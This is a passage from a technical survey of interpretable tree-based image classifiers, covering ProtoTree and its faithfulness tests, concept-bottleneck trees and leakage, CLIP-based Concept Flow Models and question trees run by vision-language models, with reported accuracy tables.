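If the leaf for a red chest without a stripe assigns the Scarlet Tanager a probability of 0.9 and the other leaves assign it zero, the weighted average over the leaves is 0.57.

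An image takes the left branch when none of its patches is close enough to the prototype. This is weaker evidence than seeing that the feature is missing, because the feature may be out of view. For example, a bird photographed from behind shows no stripe near the eye, even if its species has one.

### Training, pruning and replacing the prototypes

The designer chooses the tree's height in advance. A height of 9 gives 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. To classify birds, Nauta and colleagues started from a ResNet50 trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals. They kept most of its weights fixed for 30 passes through the training images, then adjusted the network and the prototypes together by gradient descent. The method needs only class labels, but they also cropped additional training images using the bounding boxes (rectangles around each bird) supplied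 with the photographs.

Gradient descent gave poorer results for the leaves, so they have a separate rule. For each training photograph $x$ of class $y$, leaf $\ell$ earns credit equal to its share of the probability that the tree gave to the correct class:

$$c_{\ell,y} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sigma(c_\ell)_y\, \pi_\ell(x)}{\hat{y}_y(x)}$$

Here $\sigma(c_\ell)_y$ is the probability of class $y$ in the leaf, $\pi_\ell(x)$ is the photograph's path probability and $\hat{y}_y(x)$ is the tree's total probability for the class. A softmax turns the credits into the leaf's new class probabilities. A leaf with 10 credits for one species and none for the other 199 gives that species a probability of 0.99. A leaf with almost no credits keeps probabilities near 1/200 for every species. This is why almost all leaves end up either predicting one class or giving all classes nearly equal probabilities.

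Pruning removes every leaf whose highest class probability is 0.01 or less, because a leaf whose probabilities are all this low is useless for prediction. If this removes every leaf on one side of a node, the node can be removed too, because it has only one branch left. On average over five training runs, pruning reduced the number of prototypes from 511 to about 202 and left the accuracy at 82.2%.

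A binary tree with 202 nodes has 203 leaves, about one for each species. Under hard routing, nearly every species therefore has a single path that all its photographs must follow. This is difficult for species whose males and females look different. Female Scarlet Tanagers are mostly yellow-green, so unless the species had another leaf elsewhere in the tree, a photograph of a female would have to pass the test for a red chest for some other reason.

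The size of the pruned tree depends mostly on the number of classes. A tree of height 7 had 128 leaves for 200 species and reached only 41.8% accuracy. A height of 8 was enough to reach 81.0%, and a height of 11 reached 82.4% with 207 prototypes after pruning.

Until this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. Nauta and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest vector from any position in the training photographs of species still reachable below the node, and show the reader the corresponding image patch. The prototypes moved an average distance of only 0.002, and accuracy did not fall. ProtoPNet replaces its prototypes repeatedly during training, but the tree needed only one replacement at the end.

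### Following one path

Soft routing uses every leaf, so Nauta and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the explanation to a single path. The first picks the leaf with the highest path probability. It agreed with the soft tree on 99.9% of test images and was 82.19% accurate. The second starts at the root and always takes the more probable branch. It agreed with the soft tree on 98.7% of test images and was 82.07% accurate. Paths had 8.3 prototypes on average and ranged from 3 to 9.

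Hardening reduces accuracy far less in ProtoTree than in the tree of Wan and colleagues, where it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.8 points for ResNet18. This is probably because most of ProtoTree's nodes give one branch nearly all the probability.

As in that tree, only the greedy path is a list of tests that the photograph passed. Following this path gives a different class from the soft tree on about 75 of the 5,794 test photographs (1.3%).

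### The comparison with ProtoPNet

Nauta and colleagues report 82.2% accuracy for a single tree and 79.2% for ProtoPNet, though the tree has a tenth as many prototypes. The tree uses ResNet50 and ProtoPNet uses the smaller ResNet34, so the gap could reflect the network, its pretraining or the tree.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, trained both models on ResNet50. Their ProtoTree reached 83.1% on the bird photographs and their ProtoPNet 72.5%, even though ProtoPNet had the easier task of classifying photographs cropped to the bird. The gap may reflect weaker tuning of ProtoPNet, which scored only 71.4% in their tests on photographs of 196 car models, compared with the 86.1% its developers had reported. A fair comparison would also need an ordinary ResNet50 classifier with the same pretraining,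 to show how much accuracy the tree loses. Nauta and colleagues don't report one.

They suggest that their results call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability into question, but the evidence from a single tree is thin. On the birds, the less interpretable models they compared scored between 85.8% and 87.5%, three to five points higher than one tree. On the cars, those models scored 93.6% to 93.8%, and one tree reached 86.6%. Averaging five trees raised the accuracy on birds to 87.2%, but the explanation then contained 1,008 prototypes, with up to 45 on the paths for one photograph.

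### Unclear roots and a leaf for the catbird

Nauta and colleagues found that most prototypes were sensible and that similar species were close together in the tree. Warblers shared a subtree, and for cars, vans were on one side of the tree and pickup trucks on the other. Some prototypes connected unrelated classes by one shared feature, such as a green patch found on both the Mallard and the Ruby-throated Hummingbird.

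The nodes near the root were often harder to understand. The root prototype has to divide all 200 species into two groups with one patch from one photograph, and there may be no bird part that does this well. This matters because every photograph passes through the root, while a clear node near a leaf may apply to only two or three species. As a remedy, Nauta and colleagues propose nodes with more than two branches and several prototypes.

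They also could not always tell which part of the image a match was based on. On the path of a Tree Swallow, one prototype might have matched either the bird's white chest or a curved branch like the one in the prototype's photograph.

Other prototypes seemed to show no bird. The path for a White-breasted Nuthatch included a patch of sky, and one node used a green leaf to separate the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern. In the training photographs, terns usually appear against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues interpret such nodes as biases that the network had learned and the tree revealed. They suggest that a person could replace an unwanted prototype with a patch chosen by hand.

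This argument for the method is attractive because the same shortcut would be hidden in an ordinary classifier, but it holds only if the node responds to what its picture shows.

### Does the node respond to the patch it shows?

After the replacement step, the prototype is exactly the vector computed at one position of a training photograph. That vector may describe more than the patch at that position, because each position in the last layer of a deep CNN can draw on a much larger area, possibly the entire image. ProtoTree does not account for this when it draws the patch. It takes the position of the best match in the seven-by-seven grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

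Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the drawn patches in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They ranked the pixels by how important the patch made them appear, blacked out up to 2% of the image in small steps, and measured how much of the similarity to the prototype remained. If the patch is right, the similarity should drop sharply. As a baseline, they ranked the pixels at random.

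They also tried two methods that trace the similarity back through the layers of the network. SmoothGrads averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) passes the similarity score backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The table gives their results for a ProtoTree on the bird photographs, with prototypes before the slash and patches of test images after it.

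| How the patch is drawn | Average similarity remaining | Patches that miss the bird |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree's own method | 0.98 / 0.95 | 35.4% / 51.9% |
| SmoothGrads | 0.91 / 0.82 | 8.7% / 14.5% |
| PRP | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| Random pixels | 0.99 / 0.98 | – |

Blacking out the patches that ProtoTree shows had barely more effect than blacking out random pixels. The result on the cars was similar, with scores of 0.96 for prototypes and 0.99 for random pixels, where a lower score means a larger effect. ProtoPNet's patches did better on the cropped birds, at 0.39 against 0.77, partly because the bird fills more of a cropped photograph and a patch is more likely to land on it.

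The test is somewhat harsh on the tree. When Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out more of the image in the order given by PRP, the similarity to a ProtoTree prototype fell below a fifth of its original value only after they had removed about 7% of the pixels. One cell of the seven-by-seven grid covers about 2% of the image. Even a perfectly placed patch of that size would therefore leave out most of what the node uses. They suspect that the prototypes cover larger areas because many classes share them. (Their formula squares the distance, unlike the one in Nauta and colleagues' paper, which would move the threshold for "present" from 0.693 to 0.83.)

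The last column shows that more than a third of the prototypes appeared to lie in the background with ProtoTree's own drawings, but only one did with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that ProtoTree's drawings create a false impression of bias. If they are right, the node with the catbird's green leaf was probably responding to a bird near the leaf, and the user who replaced the prototype by hand would have been fixing a problem that did not exist.

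Their measure can't fully settle this, since a patch counts as missing the bird only if less than 5% of it overlaps the bird's outline. A region that is nine-tenths leaf and one-tenth catbird counts as hitting the bird. In their illustration, the drawn patches contain tree branches, and the better methods show that the network was also using the bird. PRP is more faithful than the original drawings, but removing the pixels it selected still left 78% of the similarity on average. A direct test of the Gray Catbird node would be to paint out the leaf, then the bird, and compare the distances, but neither group reports doing this.

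Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, leave everything inside the displayed box untouched and search for small changes outside it that weaken the match. If the explanation were right, these changes would not affect the match. In one of their illustrations, the strength of the match falls by 75%. To correct this, they train the network on each image twice, once complete and once with everything outside the box masked, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps.

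*Keep the Faith* (2023) instead corrects how the patches are drawn. It makes small changes to ProtoPNet's design, then divides the similarity score among the pixels using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. On a test that removes pixels in order of importance, its explanations outperform ProtoPNet's by a factor of more than a thousand. The paper describes the same correction as easy to apply to ProtoTree.

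### Similar to the network and similar to a person

Even if a patch were drawn correctly, a small distance between two vectors would not mean that the patches look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* on ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs.

One experiment added noise to photographs that the network classified correctly. The noise was too faint for people to notice, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. It was chosen to make a prototype of a bird's head match some other place better, such as the stomach. The experiment tested the five best-matching prototypes on each of 200 photographs. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The network still classified the noisy images correctly, so its predictions gave no sign that the explanations had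 become absurd.

Training the networks to resist such noise cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy dropped by about 20 points.

The other experiment tested a change more likely to occur in practice than this noise. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left the other 100 species alone, which could happen by accident if someone merged two collections. The ResNet-34 network scored 82.1% on test photographs compressed in the same pattern but 46.1% on the original test photographs, though a person would see almost no difference between the two sets.

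The network had learned to use the traces of compression, but the explanations still showed heads and wings, so a user who read them would not have found the fault. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed photographs at random during training, accuracy was 76.6% on the mixed test set and 77.7% on the originals. The match scores also became steadier, though not completely stable.

They present their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes can be useful. They did not test trees, but the weakness comes from comparing CNN vectors, which ProtoTree also does. A node uses only the smallest distance, so noise that moved the best match from head to stomach would leave an image's route unchanged, but the reader would see a stomach beside a head. A change in compression could do more damage by pushing a distance of 0.6 above 0.693, which would send the photograph down the other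 branch.

Nauta and colleagues had noticed a milder version themselves, as they could not always tell why the model scored an image as highly similar to a prototype. They suggest showing whether colour or shape mattered most, or showing a cluster of patches instead of a single patch. User studies can measure how well people predict such matches.

### Prototype models up to 2026

A ProtoTree is now fairly easy to examine. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024), in *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*, reimplement ProtoTree and ProtoPNet and offer several ways of drawing the patches, including the random baseline. They also published six trained trees for the bird photographs.

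Newer evaluations have mostly studied models other than ProtoTree, which *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) leaves out. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a transformer, with patches from photographs of cars. An algorithm chose the patches by searching for the closest vectors. The network still classified bird species with 85% accuracy, but its explanations now compared birds with cars.

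This was deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training would pick patches of birds. But it shows that high accuracy after the replacement step is no evidence that the pictures mean anything. Nauta and colleagues found that replacement does not reduce accuracy, which supports only their claim that the vectors barely moved. It is unclear whether a ProtoTree would stay accurate after the same sabotage, since its threshold leaves little room for a poor match.

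PIP-Net, a later prototype network by Nauta and colleagues, is designed to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgement. Before learning the classes, it trains on pairs of altered versions of the same image and learns to give both the same prototypes. It replaces the tree with a scoring sheet of positive weights, so a prediction no longer follows a single path. Baniecki and Biecek also planted a hidden trigger in a PIP-Net they had trained to recognise malignant skin lesions. The trigger changed the prediction but not the explanation.

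Another weakness is that the prototypes in such networks usually represent the same few concepts, according to Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. To obtain distinct parts for each class, the researchers cluster the features of large pretrained vision models. They also propose scores for how distinct and how comprehensive the parts are.

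Few prototype-based image classifiers use a tree. *ProtoMask* (2025), which uses image segmentation to guide its prototypes, lists only HPNet, ProtoTree and ViT-Net as designs with a tree or hierarchy. HPNet is older than ProtoTree and follows a taxonomy fixed in advance. ViT-Net puts a tree of prototypes on top of a vision transformer. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) criticizes several later prototype networks for not replacing each prototype with its nearest training patch, a step they skip because accuracy is higher without it. If a tree skips this step, the prototype at a node doesn't exactly match any training patch, so the picture shown for it is only the nearest example.

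Researchers have also applied the idea to data other than photographs. *ST-Tree with Interpretability for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2024) gives each node a prototype for a stretch of a time series. PivotTree (2024) compares an input with complete stored examples, and *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (2026) extends this approach. Using complete examples avoids the question of which pixels a patch should cover, but a reader shown two whole photographs has to guess which of their shared features mattered.

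## Trees over concepts named in advance

The reader of a prototype tree has to put its patches into words. Trees over named concepts start with words such as "wheel" or "striped" and test how an image scores on them.

### Reading concepts out of a trained network

*Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, a 2019 workshop paper by Conner Chyung, Michael Tsang and Yan Liu, applies this idea to an existing network. The concepts come from BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labelled regions for materials, colours, scenes and other concepts. Chyung, Tsang and Liu kept the roughly 200 concepts with at least 1,000 examples and counted a concept as present in an image if any pixel had its label.

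They ran these images through a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, then averaged and compressed the activations at several depths. For each concept they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether the concept was present, using equal numbers of images with and without it. They discarded every classifier with an accuracy below 75%. The classifiers worked best on the third of the network's four main blocks of layers, where they averaged 84.4% accuracy. The five most accurate classifiers in that block all detected colours, such as black, grey and white.

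For the tree, Chyung, Tsang and Liu used a different set of photographs, Natural Images, which has 6,899 photographs in eight classes. They retrained only the final layer of ResNet50 on this set. They then represented each photograph as a row of yes-or-no answers, one for each concept, and trained the tree to predict the network's output class from those answers. On a version with four classes (flower, dog, car and person), a CART tree with a depth of 5 gave the same class as the network on 91.3% of images. This tree classifies a photograph with a wheel as a car, and one with an eyebrow but no wheel as a person.

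The reliability of these rules depends on the wheel classifier. If it had barely passed the 75% mark, and 100 of 400 photographs showed cars, it would find wheels in 75 of the cars and in 75 of the other 300 photographs, so half of its detections would be false. The real classifier must have done better, or the tree could not have agreed with the network so often. But Chyung and colleagues measured its accuracy on BRODEN, and it may separate cars from dogs and flowers by something that usually accompanies wheels, such as a road.

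They also infer from the nodes which concepts are significant to the network. A linear classifier can find information in the activations that the network never uses for its prediction, so this inference would need a test like the one Hada and colleagues did with masks. The four classes also look so different that many other sets of concepts might have separated them equally well.

### A tree as the last step of a concept bottleneck

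In a concept bottleneck, the concepts are part of the classifier. A concept predictor $f$ computes scores $\hat{c} = f(x)$ for an image $x$, and a label predictor $g$ maps these scores to a class. If $g$ is a tree, its paths are the actual rules the classifier uses to get from concepts to classes.

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) compared such a tree with Entropy-Net, a small neural network from which logical rules can be extracted. On the CUB-200-2011 birds, with 45 concepts, the extracted rules matched Entropy-Net's predictions 46.9% of the time. The tree's rules always match its predictions because it predicts by following them. However, Entropy-Net was more accurate, at 65.2% against the tree's 55.6%.

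Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales (2024), in *On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models*, put a soft tree on top of a CNN that extracts the concepts. They explored several ways of training the two together by gradient descent and report competitive results on two image datasets. A node in a soft tree typically computes the probability of one branch from a weighted sum of all its inputs:

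$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \hat{c} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *Concept Flow Models* points out that every node in the tree of Rodríguez and colleagues receives the full list of concepts. The CUB bird dataset is commonly used with 112 concepts, which would mean 112 weights at each node. Although each concept has a readable name, the node would be as hard to read as an oblique split over filters.

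There are three standard ways to train the two halves. In independent training, $g$ learns from the concept labels that people assigned. In sequential training, $g$ learns from the scores of a finished concept predictor. Joint training adjusts both halves at once to reduce

$$L = L_Y + \lambda_C L_C$$

where $L_Y$ measures errors in the class, $L_C$ measures errors in the concepts, and $\lambda_C$ sets how much the concepts count. A bottleneck can also be hard, with each score rounded to 0 or 1 before it reaches $g$, or soft, with the score left as it is.

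### How a class leaks through a score

Suppose two species of woodpecker are equally striped. The concept predictor gives photographs of species A a "striped" score of 0.62 and photographs of species B a score of 0.58. A hard bottleneck rounds both to 1, so a tree over the rounded scores can't separate the species by their stripes. A tree over the soft scores can classify every photograph correctly by testing whether "striped" is above 0.60.

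The node seems to be about stripes, but both species have them, so the difference of 0.04 must come from something else in the photographs, such as the colour of the head or the kind of tree behind the bird. This is leakage, and it also undermines a main attraction of concept bottlenecks, that a person can correct a concept and see the class change. If a user notices the score of 0.58 for a plainly striped bird of species B and correctly raises it to 1, the tree wrongly changes its answer to species A.

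Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as the information that the soft scores $\hat{c}$ provide about the class $y$ beyond what the hard labels $c$ already provide:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

$H$ is the entropy that remains once the values after the bar are known. With 50 photographs of each species, knowing that a bird is striped leaves 1 bit of entropy and knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

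To estimate leakage, Ragkousis and Parbhoo start with a tree trained on hard concept labels, with a minimum number of images in each leaf. They don't compare it with a separate tree grown on soft scores, because that tree may use different tests from the root down, and then its nodes have no counterparts in the hard tree. Instead, for the images in each leaf, they replace the labels tested on its path with soft scores and leave all other concepts hard. If the algorithm can now split the leaf under the same minimum size, the soft scores must have supplied the information for the split, and the split's information gain estimates the leakage. An optional last step merges the resulting sub-trees into the main tree.

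The effect of joint training is clear in the experiments on Morpho-MNIST, which describes handwritten digits by properties such as thickness, length and slant. The bird experiments used only 45 of the 112 concepts, so that some information would be missing.

| Tree | Digits: class accuracy | Digits: concept accuracy | Birds: class accuracy | Birds: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts only | 47.2% | 89.9% | 46.5% | 94.8% |
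| Soft scores at the leaves, sequential training | 49.6% | 89.9% | 47.4% | 94.8% |
| Soft scores everywhere, sequential training | 48.4% | 89.9% | 55.6% | 94.8% |
| Soft scores at the leaves, joint training, $\lambda_C$ = 100 | 50.7% | 90.6% | 56.3% | 95.0% |
| Soft scores at the leaves, joint training, $\lambda_C$ = 1 | 67.3% | 87.9% | 56.4% | 94.8% |
| Soft scores at the leaves, joint training, $\lambda_C$ = 0.1 | 83.2% | 83.4% | 56.6% | 94.2% |

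Thickness, length and slant identify a digit less than half the time. With joint training and a small $\lambda_C$, scores with the same names identify it 83% of the time, while the concept predictions get worse. The network is storing the digit's identity in scores that are supposed to describe its shape. On the birds, class accuracy differs by about ten points between the rows, but concept accuracy barely changes, so it would not have revealed the problem.

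The tree also shows where the leakage happens. In a smaller experiment with only the digits 6, 8 and 9, the hard tree had 15 paths. After sequential training, the soft scores extended three of them, so a reader could accept the other 12 as they stood. After joint training, they extended six. One path that was extended in both cases had an accuracy of 44.9% in the hard tree. With sequentially trained scores, a split on "large length" raised the accuracy to 57.7%, with an information gain of 0.23 bits. With jointly trained scores, the accuracy rose to 80.7% and the gain to 0.97 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to tell three equally common digits apart.

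On the bird data, total leakage shrank as Ragkousis and Parbhoo added more of the missing concepts. This suggests that a longer list of relevant concepts can itself reduce leakage, since the exact scores then help the tree less.

One of their examples closely resembles the invented woodpeckers. The hard tree could not distinguish the Red-bellied Woodpecker from the Red-headed Woodpecker using the available concepts. The sub-tree separated them by whether the predictor gave a solid breast pattern a probability above 70%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo had calibrated the scores, so concepts with a score of 0.7 should be present about 70% of the time, and they consider this rule intuitive. The rule could be sound if the breast of one species is more obviously solid, but the predictor could also be responding to the red head. The information gain is the same in both cases, so the method can identify nodes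 that use more than the label, but not whether the extra information concerns the named concept.

The method needs concept labels for every training image, and its trees are far less accurate than an ordinary network, which reached 84.4% on the bird images.

### A few concepts for each node

*Concept Flow Models*, by Ya Wang and Adrian Paschke, needs no labelled concepts and gives each node its own small list of concepts. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns images into vectors and the other turns text into vectors, and the vectors for a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. The cosine similarity between the vectors for an image and the phrase "pointed ears" can therefore serve as the image's score for that concept.

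To build the tree, Wang and Paschke average the CLIP vectors of each class's training images. They then cluster these averages with Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups that add the least to the spread within groups. This gives a binary tree. They remove the nodes that joined groups close together, so the remaining nodes have several children. In most of their experiments, four inner nodes remain. A language model then names each group from the classes in it.

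The concepts also come from a language model, which writes short phrases for each class. The candidate concepts for a node are the phrases for all classes below it, except those that contain a class name or nearly repeat another phrase. A regression with the same kind of penalty that TAO uses then selects the phrases whose scores best separate the classes. Nodes with more children receive more concepts.

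At node $v$, the probability of moving to child $j$ is

$$p_{v \to j} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(\tilde{z}\, \tilde{C}_v^T)\, W_v}{T_v}\right)_j$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the image vector and $\tilde{C}_v$ holds the vectors of the node's phrases, all scaled to length one. $W_v$ contains a trained weight for each pair of phrase and child, and $T_v$ is a trained number that makes the decision sharper or softer.

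Suppose the root has only two phrases, "fur texture" and "side doors", and a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.25 and 0.18 with them. The weights are 10 and −10 for the child "animal", and −10 and 10 for "vehicle", so the scores are 0.7 and −0.7. Dividing by $T_v$ = 0.5 gives 1.4 and −1.4, and the softmax then gives the animal branch a probability of 0.94. If the next node gives cat a probability of 0.80, the path probability for cat is 0.94 × 0.80 = 0.75. The model multiplies each class's path probability by a trained constant for that class and predicts the class with the highest result. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the correct class's result, much like the path loss of neural-backed decision trees.

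Training changes only the weights, temperatures and constants in the tree. The image encoder is a frozen CLIP model, which in the main experiments is a transformer rather than a CNN. The tree therefore explains a new classifier built on CLIP's vectors, but not an existing image classifier or how CLIP turns pixels into a vector.

### What random words and random groups achieve

Wang and Paschke also replaced the phrases with random strings of one to five words from an English dictionary. On CIFAR-10, a flat concept bottleneck, which feeds all the scores into a single linear layer, reached 89.8% accuracy with 64 of these strings. A linear classifier applied directly to the CLIP vectors reached 94.6%.

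Random phrases work because each score measures the image vector in some direction, and enough measurements determine the vector. Take an image vector with two entries, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two phrases that point along (1, 0) and (1, 1). Ignoring the scaling to length one, the scores are $z_1$ and $z_1 + z_2$. Subtracting the first score from the second gives $z_2$, so a linear layer over the scores can compute anything it could compute from the image vector. What the phrases mean doesn't matter. CLIP's vectors here have 512 entries, so about 512 different phrases are enough to recover the whole vector, and easy datasets need far fewer.

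The tree limits this leakage because it divides the phrases among its nodes. With 64 random phrases in total, its accuracy was 76.0%, nearly 14 points below the flat model. But with 512, the tree reached 90.4% and the flat model 92.6%. The gap also nearly closed when Wang and Paschke gave each node as many phrases as the flat model had in total. With 16 phrases at every node, the tree scored 76.0%, and a flat model with 16 phrases scored 76.9%. So the protection against leakage comes from using few phrases per decision, and the hierarchy helps only by keeping that number small.

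They then compared random phrases with meaningful ones, using a total of 60 phrases for CIFAR-10, one per class for ImageNet, and two per class for the other datasets. The tree's concepts came from the same candidates as those of LaBo, an earlier flat model whose concepts were written by a language model.

| Dataset | Linear classifier, no concepts | Flat, random phrases | Flat, meaningful (LaBo) | Tree, random phrases | Tree, meaningful |
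|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 95.0% | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 71.7% | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 75.3% | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

On ImageNet, the flat model is no more accurate with meaningful concepts than with random dictionary words. The tree gains 3.3 points from meaningful phrases, but with random words it still reaches 96% of its full accuracy. On the bird dataset, where species often differ in a small detail, meaningful phrases add 18.6 points to the tree's accuracy. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that such a model's predictions depend on what its named concepts mean, especially when there are many concepts and the classes are easy to separate.

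Even the gain from meaningful phrases has two possible sources. The regression picks the phrases that separate the classes best, whatever they say, and Wang and Paschke seem to have drawn the random phrases without this step. They did test a random choice among the meaningful candidates, and putting those results beside the others helps to separate the two effects:

| Phrases at the nodes | CIFAR-10 | UCF-101 | CUB-200-2011 |
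|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | 76.5% | 72.8% | 47.1% |
| Relevant phrases, chosen at random | 81.3% | 81.8% | 57.5% |
| Relevant phrases, chosen by regression | 92.3% | 85.4% | 65.8% |

The last row comes from a separate run, so it differs slightly from the table above. Relevance adds about 5 points and selection 11 on CIFAR-10, while on the actions relevance adds 9 and selection 4. A fairer control would also let the regression choose among thousands of random phrases.

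The tree has a clearer advantage when a model is limited to a few concepts per class. On CIFAR-10, with an average of five concepts per class, the tree reached 90.7% accuracy and PCBM, another flat model, reached 85.9%. Part of that gap may come from the concept lists, because PCBM takes its concepts from an existing database of general knowledge. Without such a limit, a class on CIFAR-100 still depends on about 55 concepts in the tree, compared with 184 in the flat model. The published explanations list only the top three at each step.

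In another control, Wang and Paschke replaced the hierarchy, building trees from random groups of classes and from the weights of a linear classifier, as Wan and colleagues do.

| Groups of classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UCF-101 | CUB-200-2011 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.8% | 70.0% | 81.5% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| From classifier weights | 91.0% | 71.1% | 82.3% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
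| From CLIP's image vectors | 92.3% | 72.2% | 85.4% | 65.8% | 71.2% |

The random groups were always the least accurate. They lowered accuracy by 11 points on TinyImageNet but by only 1.4 on CIFAR-10, so on CIFAR-10 a tree that first separates animals from vehicles is barely more accurate than one that first separates two arbitrary sets. A sensible hierarchy makes the path easier to read, but accuracy on an easy dataset does not show that the classifier needed it.

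When Wang and Paschke removed the concepts and let each node use the whole CLIP vector, accuracy rose to 94.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the linear classifier's, and from 85.4% to 93.7% on the action dataset. Nearly all the accuracy lost in the full model therefore comes from using the concepts.

Individual paths mix good and bad reasons. For a photograph of a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, the final step appropriately used "weight plates visible on barbell". The first step took its branch with a probability of 98.9%, but its strongest concepts were "standing musician posture", "padded weightlifting bench support" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the last came from the word "clean" in the name of the lift. In another case, the model mistook a parking meter for a reel. One step on that path had a probability of only 69%, which at least shows the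 user where the model was uncertain, but the path's concepts, such as "tactical utility belt", had little to do with the picture.

### Asking a question at every node

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. With such a model, a tree needs no concept scores, because each node can contain a question such as "Does the sign have a red border?" and branch on the model's answer. Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *MYOPIA*.

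A language model wrote four trees, one each for German traffic signs, handwritten digits, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 90 kinds of everyday object from MSCOCO. One prompt proposed questions for a node, and another rated them for clarity, visual relevance and how evenly they split the classes. A person then checked each tree. Every leaf holds one class. To classify an image, a vision-language model answers one question at a time about it, with no memory of earlier answers, and each answer sends the image down a single branch. The alternative, direct prompting, shows the model the image and the full list of classes and asks it to pick one.

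| Images | Classes | GPT-4o: direct / tree | Qwen-VL Max: direct / tree | LLaMA-3.2 11B: direct / tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 71.1% / 57.7% | 47.1% / 24.6% | 37.1% / 33.2% |
| Digits | 10 | 91.5% / 34.6% | 94.4% / 29.3% | 59.3% / 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.9% / 76.0% | 77.6% / 56.6% | 36.7% / 16.4% |
| Everyday objects | 90 | 72.8% / 46.7% | 74.8% / 39.7% | 23.8% / 3.7% |

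The tree was less accurate than direct prompting in all 12 comparisons, by 4 to 65 points, and used 2.5 to 6.3 times as many calls to the model. Direct prompts have the advantage of including all the class names, but when Mesabah and colleagues added the list to GPT-4o's tree questions in a small trial, accuracy changed by only −5 to +4 points. In one variant, where the prompts also contained descriptions of the classes and the image, Qwen-VL's tree reached 52.3% on the traffic signs, more than any of its other results on them. All three models are some way behind the newest ones, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap may be larger or smaller with newer models.

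To find out why accuracy fell, Mesabah and colleagues first tested visual grounding, the ability to recognise in an image what the model knows in words. They asked each model the questions on the correct class's path, first giving it only the class name and then only the image. GPT-4o answered 88.2% of the questions correctly from the name and 78.8% from the image, a difference of 9.5 points averaged over the datasets. The gap was 13.8 points for Qwen-VL and 12.6 for LLaMA. Some questions were also hard from the name alone. GPT-4o answered only a third of the questions correctly for the traffic sign "End Truck Passing Ban".

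Such errors add up along the path because a hard tree cannot return to an earlier question. GPT-4o answered 89% of the everyday-object questions correctly from the image, and the average image in that tree needs about six answers. At that rate, all of an image's answers would be correct about 51% of the time, close to the tree's actual accuracy of 46.7%. On the traffic signs, the three models together chose the right branch 86.7% of the time at the root and about 75% at each of the next two levels, so mistakes were already common near the top of the tree.

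The choice of questions may make this worse. Questions that split the remaining classes evenly were answered correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for lopsided ones. Tree-growing algorithms usually favour even splits because they shorten the path. The relationship is weak and comes from only four trees, but it suggests choosing questions that a model can answer reliably, even if the tree gets deeper.

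The third source of loss is the answer format. A program searches the model's reply for a permitted answer, and if it finds none, the image gets no class. This happened on 10.8% of paths for CIFAR-10 and 22.0% for the everyday objects, mostly because LLaMA answered yes-or-no questions in full sentences. A more tolerant program recovered 1.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy. Averaged over the three models, that closed between 8% (digits) and 21% (CIFAR-10) of the gap to direct prompting.

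The digits are the clearest example of what such a tree explains. GPT-4o named 91.5% of them correctly when asked directly, but answered only 63% of the tree's questions about their shape correctly from the image. It can evidently recognise an 8 without reliably answering a question about its loops, so the tree's questions do not reflect how the model recognises digits by itself.

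## How nodes get their names and whether the names hold

If the concepts a tree tests are not named in advance, a person or a program has to name existing filters or groups of classes. The usual procedures almost always return a name, even when no good one exists.

### The nearest body part

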